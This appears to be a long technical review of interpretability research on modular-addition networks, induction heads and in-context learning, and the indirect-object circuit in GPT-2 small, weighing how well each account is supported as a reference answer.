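McCracken and colleagues tested the fit in MLP networks and transformers with one to four layers, under many training settings. When they replaced neurons with the fitted waves, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent in a large share of the settings. Degree 1 was enough for every layer of the MLP networks and for the first layer of the transformers, but later transformer layers also needed terms in a + b.

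The higher-level algorithm comes from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, the remainders for those factors determine the answer. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a *coset*, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only one number belongs to all of these cosets.

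A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no factors to use, so McCracken and colleagues introduce *approximate cosets*. Modulo 66, a wave at frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has exactly the same value at 0, 6 and 12. Modulo 67, which is prime, the same frequency repeats about every 6.09 numbers, and the values at 0, 6 and 12 are 1, 0.996 and 0.982. A neuron tuned to this wave responds strongly to numbers that almost share a remainder. Each key frequency boosts a different group of candidate answers, and the right answer is the one that they all boost.

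This account helps explain why networks use so few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for the right answer to clearly outscore every wrong one grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their inequality implies that four random frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer, which scores 4, leads every wrong answer by more than 0.4. Nanda and colleagues found about that many frequencies. The number in trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus. However, McCracken and colleagues don't know why training settles on a few. MLP networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn all the available frequencies, about half as many as the modulus.

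The weakness of this unification is that a network can meet its conditions easily. As the paper acknowledges in its appendix, the proof that neurons respond to approximate cosets works for any neuron that follows a wave, so it covers both Clock and Pizza and would cover other ways of combining waves. Networks trained modulo 66 favour frequencies that give exact cosets, which is some evidence that cosets matter to what they learn. But the account describes what Clock and Pizza have in common, so it doesn't show which of them a given network uses.

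### Does Clock occur in practice?

A follow-up, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025), addressed that question. It claims that uniform and learned attention lead to the same algorithm, and that Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". All five people who wrote the previous paper also worked on this one, so it continues the same research programme and is not an independent check.

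They compare four designs. Two are transformers from Zhong and colleagues, one with uniform attention and one with learned attention. The other two have no attention. One adds the embeddings of a and b before the MLP layer, and the other places them side by side, so that the layer receives both in full.

The argument begins with a simple neuron whose preactivation is cos(α+φ) + cos(β+ψ), where φ and ψ are its phases for the two inputs. If the phases are equal, then

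cos(α+φ) + cos(β+φ) = (cos α + cos β)·cos φ − (sin α + sin β)·sin φ

For any one neuron, cos φ and sin φ are constants, so all the neurons at this frequency receive weighted sums of the same two numbers, cos α + cos β and sin α + sin β. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint, and over all pairs of inputs they fill a disc. If φ and ψ vary independently from neuron to neuron, the weighted sums involve four numbers, cos α, sin α, cos β and sin β. These give the positions of a and b separately, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The theorem assumes that φ and ψ have the same distribution and vary continuously.

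Clock fits neither case, because it would give the MLP layer cos(α+β) and sin(α+β), which contain products of waves in a and b. The theorem rules out such products by assuming simple neurons, so it can't show that Clock is absent from trained networks. The argument against Clock depends on whether those networks' neurons are simple.

The most direct evidence comes from the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues released. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues took the neurons at one frequency in each network (21 in Clock and 17 in Pizza) and recorded their preactivations for every pair of inputs. They analysed these with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance. A true Clock would also need only two directions, but its data would form a ring with an empty middle.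 The data from both networks formed a filled disc. Neurons in the Clock network also responded most strongly when a and b were close, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had associated with Pizza.

This is strong evidence against a pure Clock in the network that Zhong and colleagues used as their example of one, at least at the frequency examined. The researchers also trained hundreds of networks beyond the two released ones and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each sampled neuron most. For neurons with equal phases, this pair should have a = b. The pairs clustered around a = b in both kinds of transformer, and the two distributions were very similar. They were 0.03 apart on a standard measure of distance, while each was between 0.17 and 0.20 from the distribution for the design that keeps the embeddings side by side.

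The paper's appendices make the claim look less absolute. In networks with learned attention, some first-layer neurons contain a second-order term in a + b as well as the simple waves, so attention acts as a weak multiplier. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recomputed gradient symmetricity over all combinations of a, b and c. The two kinds of transformer overlapped, but the distance between them was 0.775, which they label a "very strong difference". They argue that the measure detects only unequal phases. They also conclude from these measures that both transformers are "far from vector addition". This fits poorly with the main text, where both learn the disc produced by adding vectors.

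Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also tested a narrower range of settings than their claim covers. All their experiments used modulus 59 and trained on 90 per cent of the pairs, whereas Nanda and colleagues used modulus 113 and trained on 30 per cent. They did not examine Nanda and colleagues' original network.

The published description of that network suggests that it uses different mechanisms at different frequencies. At frequencies 35 and 52, attention heads form products before the MLP layer, as Clock requires. At the other three, the MLP layer would have to start from sums, much as in the simple-neuron model. Running the same principal component analysis at each of the five frequencies would test this directly. If the description is right, the original network is one of the hybrids that Zhong and colleagues expected, and neither "Clock" nor "Pizza" describes all of it.

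### Similar disputes over other operations

Researchers have also disagreed about networks that compose elements of other groups, such as two shuffles of five objects. The matrix account by Chughtai and colleagues fits their own results less well for these networks than for addition. The proposed terms explain 95 to 98 per cent of the variance in the logits for addition modulo 113, but 46 to 68 per cent for the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon and 59 per cent in one network that composes shuffles. Keeping only those terms lowered the shuffle network's loss from 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, so that network can answer correctly without the unexplained part, which the account does not identify.

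Stander, Yu, Fan and Biderman interpret such networks differently in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). McCracken and colleagues report that Stander's team trained networks on shuffles under the same conditions as Chughtai and colleagues and found circuits built on cosets. One such coset is the set of all shuffles that move the first object to third place. A network could identify the combined shuffle by working out which of several such sets it belongs to, without multiplying matrices. McCracken and colleagues say this finding refutes the claim that matrix multiplication is universal. They conjecture that networks trained on any group will contain exact or approximate cosets, but they haven't tested groups between the two extremes of addition and shuffling.

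*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposes another structure, the *ρ-set circuit*, where ρ is the usual symbol for the matrices in Chughtai and colleagues' account. It also gives compact proofs, the kind of guarantee that Yip and colleagues computed for the MLP layer. Such proofs are better for comparing accounts than counting matching patterns, because a vague account won't support a tight guarantee.

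Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime were hard to interpret because of the choice of mathematical basis. Earlier studies had found that these networks use all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* trains the architecture of Nanda and colleagues to multiply modulo 113 and finds the same dense spectrum, but the spectrum is no longer dense once the numbers are reordered.

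Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two of them adds their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 243, or 17 modulo 113. When the numbers are sorted by exponent instead of in the ordinary order, four frequencies dominate the embedding. The Gini coefficient of the embedding's spectrum rises from 0.07 to 0.58, where 0 is perfectly even and values near 1 are very concentrated. The number of neurons with more than 85 per cent of their energy at a single frequency rises from none to 496 of 512.

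The result shows how an analysis can miss simple structure by looking for waves in the wrong variable. Despite its title, the paper doesn't establish that the network uses Clock. Its evidence consists of spectra, maps of neuron activity and a decomposition of the embedding, all of which a Pizza-like network could also produce. The paper reports no ablations and states that other algorithms remain possible.

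### Where the accounts agree

The accounts of modular addition agree on how the computation begins and ends. The network represents each number by waves at certain frequencies, and for each frequency the logits contain a cosine that peaks at c = a + b. In work outside the dispute, *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained an MLP on addition modulo 97 and also found circles in both the embedding and the output weights. They argue that weight decay penalises circles less than spreading the answers over as many dimensions as possible. This could explain why training produces waves, but their theory describes a single circle, while most of the other networks use several frequencies.

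The accounts differ on how the network combines a with b:

| Account | Networks | How a and b combine |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Learned attention, mainly modulo 113 | Attention heads and the MLP layer multiply waves |
| Zhong and colleagues | Uniform to learned attention, modulo 59 | By multiplication (Clock) or averaging (Pizza), depending on the design |
| Yip and colleagues | Uniform attention, modulo 59 | The network averages, then the MLP layer doubles the angle by approximating an integral |
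| McCracken and colleagues | MLP networks and transformers, many moduli | First-layer neurons add waves, and each frequency selects an approximate coset |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | MLP networks and transformers, modulo 59 | The first layer receives a disc or a torus, never a pure Clock |

Modular addition is therefore a reliable reference answer for only some questions. A method that fails to find the original network's key frequencies has missed something real. But a method that reports that the MLP layer mostly receives sums of waves would score worse against the 2023 account, even though later evidence suggests that this finding could be right.

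## How well established are induction heads as a known mechanism?

The networks in the dispute over addition only do arithmetic. Researchers have found induction heads in ordinary language models, from two-layer ones up to one with 13 billion parameters, so the mechanism looks much more general. But people who call it a known mechanism may mean that a particular two-layer circuit exists in small models, that heads in large models with the same attention pattern use the same circuit, or that these heads drive *in-context learning*, a model's improvement from examples or earlier text in its prompt. The evidence for the circuit in small models is very good, but there is much less evidence for the other two claims.

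### How two heads continue a repeated pattern

The induction circuit applies to text of the form A B … A, such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", where A is the token "Durs" and B is "ley". It consists of a *previous-token head* in one layer and an induction head in a later layer.

The previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token there. The residual stream at the first "ley" then contains both the token "ley" and a record that "Durs" came before it. At the second "Durs", the induction head forms its query from the current token and its keys from these records. The query matches the key at "ley", so the head attends to that position and copies "ley", which raises the logit for "ley".

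In symbols, write t_j for the embedding of the token at position j, and P for the matrix that the previous-token head applies when it copies. After the first layer, the stream at position j is roughly

t_j + P·t_(j−1)

The induction head's query at position i reads t_i, and its key at position j reads P·t_(j−1). The two match when the tokens at i and j−1 are the same, so the head attends to the position just after an earlier copy of the current token. The head then copies the token at j, which does not affect the match.

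This is why the circuit needs two layers. In a one-layer model, the key at "ley" contains no information about "Durs", and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found no induction heads in such models. The circuit works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occur together in the training data, so it is not a memorised table of common word pairs.

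### The circuit in small models

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues read this circuit from the weights of a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues, an overlapping team, summarise the two properties they looked for. One product of weight matrices determines how well each query matches each key. In an induction head, it should compare the current token with what the previous-token head wrote, and its eigenvalues should be positive, which roughly means that each token matches itself. Another product, which determines how attending to a token changes the logits, should also have positive eigenvalues, so that attending to "ley" raises the logit of "ley". Every induction head in the small models they studied had both properties. The 2021 paper fully analysed only one head, though the team reports having done the same for others.

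*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes an even smaller model more completely. The model has two layers with one head each. It reads a list of items and labels, then supplies the label for one of the items. Because there are only 32 tokens and 32 positions, the researchers could work out how strongly every token or position attends to every other, which describes the model's behaviour on any input. One pattern dominates each layer. In the first, every position attends to the previous one. In the second, the query item attends to the position where the first head has stored a copy of the same item. The output layer then produces the label found there. The rest is mostly noise from the random starting weights and from training.

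They also studied why training produces this structure, using a simplified model that stores each layer's output alongside its input instead of adding the two. They prove that, if all weights start at zero and the data are suitably symmetrical, the weights can vary in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. Only three of these grew large in their experiments, which correspond to attending to the preceding item, matching the query and outputting the label. A model that could change only these three learned slightly faster than one that could change all 19. The time until the induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. The proof depends on the simplified architecture, and the task amounts to induction, so these results don't explain why the circuit forms in models trained on ordinary text.

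A network can also spread the circuit over many heads. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image to label, which came from the same class as one of the first two. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the network had to find the answer in the sequence itself. Its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent while it had learned only to choose between the two labels present, then jumped to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

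All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. Accuracy stayed at about 98 per cent after removing either the strongest head or everything else in the second layer. Removing any other single head had almost no effect. An experimenter who ablated one head at a time would therefore conclude that seven of the eight do nothing, although together they can nearly replace the strongest one. The first layer was also redundant, with three previous-token heads that could each support at least one of the strongest induction heads. Some of the information the induction heads copied came from other first-layer heads, a pattern Olsson and colleagues had not seen in their models.

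To find out why the heads appear suddenly, Singh and colleagues repeated the training with parts of the computation fixed in their finished form. When they fixed everything involved in matching, leaving only copying to learn, the loss fell smoothly. When they fixed copying instead, a short plateau and a sudden drop remained, and these mostly disappeared once they fixed the first layer as well. They conclude that there are three subcircuits (the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and copying) and that the jump comes from learning them together. More image classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while more labels did the opposite. These results support the usual description of the circuit with evidence that doesn't depend on reading finished weights.

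### What an induction score measures

MLP layers make the weights much harder to analyse, so for larger models Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour. They show the model a sequence of random tokens twice. A head qualifies if it attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token (*prefix matching*) and raises the logits of the tokens it attends to (*copying*).

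Later papers often rank heads by an *induction score*, which covers only the prefix-matching half of this definition. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write it as an average:

I = (1/(N−1)) · Σ a(i, i−N+1), with i running from N+1 to 2N−1

Here a sequence of N tokens appears twice in a row, and a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. For A B C D A B C D, N is 4, and the score is the average of the attention from the second A to the first B, the second B to the first C, and the second C to the first D. A head scores 1 if it puts all its attention there in all three cases.

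The score is computed only from attention weights, so it identifies only a behaviour. The weights show that a query matched a key, but not which earlier components supplied the information in either. Two circuits that produce the same attention pattern therefore get the same score, even if they share no other components.

The score also doesn't measure what a head does with the tokens it attends to. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in their 13-billion-parameter model that scores 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. On ordinary text, it helps the model translate between English, French and German by attending to the word whose translation should come next. They take this as a sign that induction heads can do more than literal copying, and they may be right. But a researcher who used only the attention score would group this head with one that repeats names.

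Bajaj and colleagues provide some evidence that the scores are a poor guide to how a whole model behaves. They gave models a list of 500 random words, followed by a repeat of a word from the middle of the list, and measured the probability of each possible next word. Of the four base models, Mistral's heads had the highest average score, 0.54, yet the model favoured repeating the same word again. Qwen clearly favoured the word that had come next in the list, although its heads had the lowest average score, 0.26.

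These averages are also surprisingly high, and most heads in a model score about the same. In contrast, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, describe a long tail of low-scoring heads in the 12 models they tested, which did not include these four. A cut-off from one paper may therefore pick out a quite different kind of head in another.

Ablation gives better evidence that high-scoring heads affect the output. When Bajaj and colleagues removed a single head from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, the model gave the next word in the list a probability of 0.0042. When they removed the 100 highest-scoring heads, the probability fell to 0.0002. In Mistral it fell from 0.043 to 0.014. Removing random heads usually raised the probability. The Llama models barely favoured the next word even before ablation, so ablation could change little. These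 results connect the heads to copying in several large models, but they would look the same whichever circuit produced the attention pattern.

### Do larger models use the same circuit?

GPT-2 may not always use the original circuit. Olsson and colleagues report signs of a second mechanism in it, which they call pointer arithmetic. The earlier head attends from the second "Durs" to the first one and copies its position. The later head adds one to that position and attends to the token there, "ley". The attention pattern is the same as in the original circuit, but the information enters the induction head through the query at the second "Durs" instead of the key at "ley". The small models they studied couldn't use pointer arithmetic, because their residual streams contain no positional information.

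This affects scoring because the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small contains induction heads. Someone who assumes these heads work like those in a two-layer model will expect edges that may not exist. Activation patching could distinguish the two circuits because the earlier head's important output is at a different position in each.

A test in newer models was also inconclusive. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (*A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, 2025) studied sequences in which a token's successor depends on the context. For example, a text may mention both San Antonio and San Francisco, and a model that reads "San" again has to choose between them. Some induction heads attended to every earlier successor, while others, in later layers, learned to attend mainly to those from the right context. Removing all the induction heads reduced Qwen models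 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on these sequences, while removing the same number of other heads did little harm.

The researchers then removed one previous-token head from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and observed an induction head in the next layer. If the induction head depended on the removed head as the two-head account describes, it should have stopped finding successors. It still attended mostly to successors, but almost completely lost its ability to choose the ones from the right context. Saanum and colleagues infer that the previous-token head carries information about the wider context as well as the previous token. That doesn't explain how the induction head still found successors. Other previous-token heads may have supplied the missing information, as in the network that Singh and colleagues trained, or the model may find successors in a different way. Removing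 one head isn't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

Olsson and colleagues said in 2022 that they could not reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers. Their main argument for a shared mechanism is continuity, since models of all sizes with more than one layer form these heads at a similar point in training and change in similar ways when they do. This makes a shared mechanism plausible, but GPT-2 shows that models can produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms.

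### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grows from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads form in the same period. The team saw this in models of very different sizes, but one-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

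They also tested whether the connection is causal. In one experiment they changed the attention heads so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, which does the job of a previous-token head. One-layer models then showed the same improvement in in-context learning, and models with more layers showed it earlier than before. In another, they removed heads from trained models. Almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models turned out to depend on induction heads. They had no such ablations for their largest models, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

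| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"Medium" seems generous for the claim that induction heads contribute most of the in-context learning in large models. The team had only about 15 training snapshots of these models, so two changes could appear to coincide without being closely connected. The team also raises a good alternative explanation, which is that the model may learn at this point in training to combine heads in different layers, making induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. The team calls its evidence "preliminary and indirect", but people who cite the paper tend to leave out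 this caution. Muşat and colleagues, for example, cite it as tracing most of transformers' in-context learning to induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt tested the claim in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*. These are heads whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find them, the researchers record a head's average output on ordinary prompts for a task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and insert the recorded average. The head's function-vector score is how much this raises the model's output for the right answer:

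S = f(shuffled prompt, with the head's average output inserted) − f(shuffled prompt)

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly separate. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score did not overlap with the top 2 per cent by function-vector score, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score. An experiment that removes many induction heads will therefore also remove some function-vector heads.

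Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by leaving the top function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and the other way round. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads did, whereas removing function-vector heads still lowered it considerably. In the smallest model, removing either group had a similar effect.

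They got a different result with the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects shrank as models got larger. Much of the disagreement between the two papers therefore comes from how they define in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues use the term for how much easier a long text becomes to predict, while the other paper uses it for how well a model learns a task from a few examples.

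Yin and Steinhardt's comparison isn't entirely even, though, because they choose function-vector heads by their causal effect on tasks with examples, and induction heads by an attention pattern on random tokens. This gives function-vector heads an advantage in a test on tasks with examples, even though the researchers used different tasks for choosing heads and for testing them. The control also never removes a head that ranks in the top 2 per cent on both scores. It therefore shows that models can do the tasks without induction heads that aren't also leading function-vector heads, but not that induction plays no part. In the seven models whose training the researchers could follow, many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a step towards the function-vector mechanism.

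Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated these ablations in three models of the same depth, based on a design with 3 billion parameters. One was an ordinary transformer, one grew from four layers by duplicating layers during training, and one was *looped*, meaning that it applied one block of layers twice. In all three, as Yin and Steinhardt had found, removing function-vector heads impaired learning from examples more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the difference in loss between early and late tokens more.

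The importance of each group also depends on position in the text. When Kapl and colleagues removed 9 per cent of the heads, the damage from losing function-vector heads soon levelled off along the 4,096-token context, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. In the grown and looped models, but not the ordinary one, induction heads eventually became the more important group for predicting later tokens. The grown and looped models also lost more accuracy on tasks with examples when larger shares of their induction heads were removed. In the grown model, ten of the twelve heads with the highest induction scores were copies or originals of two heads from its early four-layer stage. How much induction heads matter therefore depends partly on how the model is built.

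In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested whether training a model to do more induction improves its in-context learning. They inserted sequences of 20 random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, into ordinary training text, frequently at first and less often as training went on. Other models received reversed copies or a mixture of forward and reversed copies, and a control group trained on natural text alone. All models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

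At 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, strong induction heads appeared in earlier layers and were slightly more numerous with the inserted copies, but results on tasks with examples in the prompt were about the same as with natural text. At 1 billion parameters, the models trained on natural text did clearly better on simple tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing the next item in a series. The natural-text model also had higher early peaks in induction scores and more heads with positive scores, so more induction went along with better results at that size. These 1-billion-parameter results don't match the paper's summary, which describes more induction activity without better in-context learning.

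The evidence for the paper's conclusion therefore comes mainly from the two smaller sizes. But at those sizes, the inserted copies replaced natural text, and the models that received them were worse at predicting ordinary language. This loss could have cancelled out some benefit from the extra induction heads.

The ablations are more informative. The table gives the percentage change in the average score on the simple tasks when Sabry and Belz removed either the top induction heads in each layer or the same number of random heads.

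| Parameters | Training text | Top induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | Natural only | −22.6 | +17.0 |
| 0.13 billion | With inserted copies | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion | Natural only | −14.6 | −4.2 |
| 0.5 billion | With inserted copies | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | Natural only | −19.5 | −4.0 |
| 1 billion | With inserted copies | −14.5 | −2.6 |

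Models trained on natural text depended more on their top induction heads than models trained with inserted copies did. This held at every size, even the two where the inserted copies had produced earlier and more widespread induction activity. A strong induction score is therefore a poor guide to how much a model needs a head. The exact numbers may be unreliable, since removing random heads from the smallest model improved its score by 17 per cent. Sabry and Belz also compared induction heads only with random ones, so some of the damage may come from removing heads that also carry function vectors.

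### Using induction as a reference answer

The circuit in two-layer attention-only models is a good reference answer for location, role and algorithm, because evidence from weights, ablations and training supports it. A method tested on such a model should find the previous-token heads, the induction heads and the connection between them through the keys. But the scoring has to allow for redundancy, because in the network that Singh and colleagues trained, a method could find one induction head that recovers 98 per cent accuracy and still miss seven others that contribute.

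In a larger model, a list of heads with high induction scores can test whether a method finds heads with a particular attention pattern, but not whether it finds the right circuit. If a method reports that an induction head in GPT-2 gets its information through the query, a scorer who expects the two-layer circuit would mark this as an error, although it may well be correct.

The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning isn't a suitable reference answer for large models, because which heads matter most depends on how in-context learning is measured. In the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, a method that ranked function-vector heads above induction heads would be right about learning from examples but often wrong about predicting later tokens.

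## What is the indirect-object circuit, and how did its authors test it?

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small also contains induction heads, but they do a different job there. Wang and colleagues selected 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and gave each a role in completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They tested this selection against three criteria. Other researchers have since found faults in two of the criteria and redescribed one of the heads.

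### The task and the comparison sentences

The researchers generated their sentences from 15 templates. In each, two people appear together, and then one of them gives something to the other or speaks to them. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Each name, place and object is a single token, so sentences from the same template line up position by position. Every template has two versions, one with "John" before "Mary" in the opening clause and one with "John" after.

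"John" is the subject and "Mary" is the indirect object. Over 100,000 sentences, the mean logit difference between the indirect object and the subject was 3.56, which corresponds to the indirect object being about 35 times as probable as the subject. The model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject in 99.3 per cent of sentences, but the indirect object's average probability was only 49 per cent. Most of the remaining probability must go to words that are neither name, which the logit difference doesn't measure. The circuit therefore explains how the model ranks the two names, but not why it predicts a name.

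The comparison sentences use three different names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but either Mary or John could be the recipient. For mean ablation, the researchers averaged each head's output over comparison sentences from a single template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

### One sentence through the 26 heads

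Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting both from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer. The table shows how the circuit processes the example sentence.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
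| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Varies | Replaces the name movers when they are ablated |

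At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first one. The induction heads get the same information less directly, from what the previous-token heads wrote at "went". Later heads use the induction heads' output as a signal that "John" has occurred before, and where, rather than as a prediction that "went" comes next.

At "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) collect this information from the second "John" and add it to the name movers' queries. This makes the name movers attend to "Mary" more than to "John" and copy "Mary" to the output. The negative name movers lower the score of "Mary", but not enough to change the answer.

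The number of heads depended partly on judgement. Wang and colleagues counted 28 heads in the seven classes in a workshop version of the paper, and 26 in the final version. They call three of the 26 (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) "fuzzy" members of their classes because the heads' attention patterns are so diffuse.

### Tracing the circuit back from the output

The team found the heads by starting at the logits and working backwards with path patching, a form of activation patching that follows only chosen connections. Suppose the question is whether head 8.6 affects the name movers' queries. The procedure has three stages:

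1. Run the model on the example sentence and on a comparison sentence, and record all the activations.
2. Run the example again with head 8.6 set to its value from the comparison sentence and every other head held at its original value. Record the queries that the name movers would now compute.
3. Run the example once more, replace only those queries, let everything after them recompute, and measure the logit difference.

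Holding the other heads fixed blocks any influence that would pass through them. The MLP layers still recompute their outputs, so a "direct" connection between two heads can run through the MLP layers between them.

Wang and colleagues first patched the connection from each head to the logits. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John". They traced the S-inhibition heads' values back to two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads, and the induction heads' keys back to the previous-token heads.

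That last step is also evidence about how induction works in GPT-2, where Olsson and colleagues had reported signs of a second mechanism that uses the queries. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that influence the induction heads' queries in this task and found no significant effect, so the evidence favours the two-layer account for these heads and sentences.

Path patching shows that one head influences another, but not what information passes between them. The researchers therefore used a *copy score* to test whether the name movers copy names. They took the stream at a name after the first MLP layer, calculated what a head would write if it attended only to that name, and checked whether the same name was among the five tokens with the highest resulting logits. All three name movers passed for more than 95 per cent of names, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. On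 real sentences, the more a name mover attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. When the researchers reversed the sign of the output, the negative name movers scored 98 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for an average head. Together with the patching results, these scores make copying the best-supported role in the circuit.

The S-inhibition heads took more work to analyse, because they could be passing on either the name "John" or the position of its first occurrence. The researchers separated the two by patching in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the two names in the opening clause inverts the information about position, and replacing the names with random ones makes the information about the name useless. The table gives the resulting logit differences, where a negative value means the model prefers "John".

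| Information about the name | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position alone is enough to reverse the answer, while inverting the name alone only halves the logit difference. A simple sum fits all six values with a mean error of 7 per cent of the baseline:

logit difference ≈ 2.31·p + 0.99·t

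Here p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for original, random or inverted information about the name. The position information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching their outputs with altered positions had at least 88 per cent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, but patching in different names at the same positions had less than 8 per cent of that effect. Giving the sentence a longer opening changed nothing, which suggests that the heads pass on the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than an absolute position.

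This is some of the best evidence in the paper, and it suggests that the three-step summary is slightly misleading. The summary describes removing a repeated name, but the heads mostly send later heads information about which position to avoid.

The evidence for the earliest heads is weaker. On sequences of random tokens, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads did, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five heads with the highest induction scores. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three at finding duplicates, but the fuzzy head 0.10 didn't stand out. The researchers say they ran out of time to confirm these roles from the weights. They also don't know why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

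### Heads that take over after an ablation

To check for missing heads, the team ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, they found that other heads now raised the logit of "Mary" and that the negative name movers had become less negative. They labelled as backup name movers the eight heads that had an effect above 2 per cent and did not belong to another class. They call this cut-off arbitrary.

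The heads with this label behave quite differently from one another in the intact model. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 act much like name movers, while 10.2 and 11.9 attend to both names equally and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. Two of the eight, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot respond to the ablation because they never read a name mover's output. They are in the same layer as two of the name movers and one layer before the third. Their measured effect can change only because the final layer normalisation rescales it.

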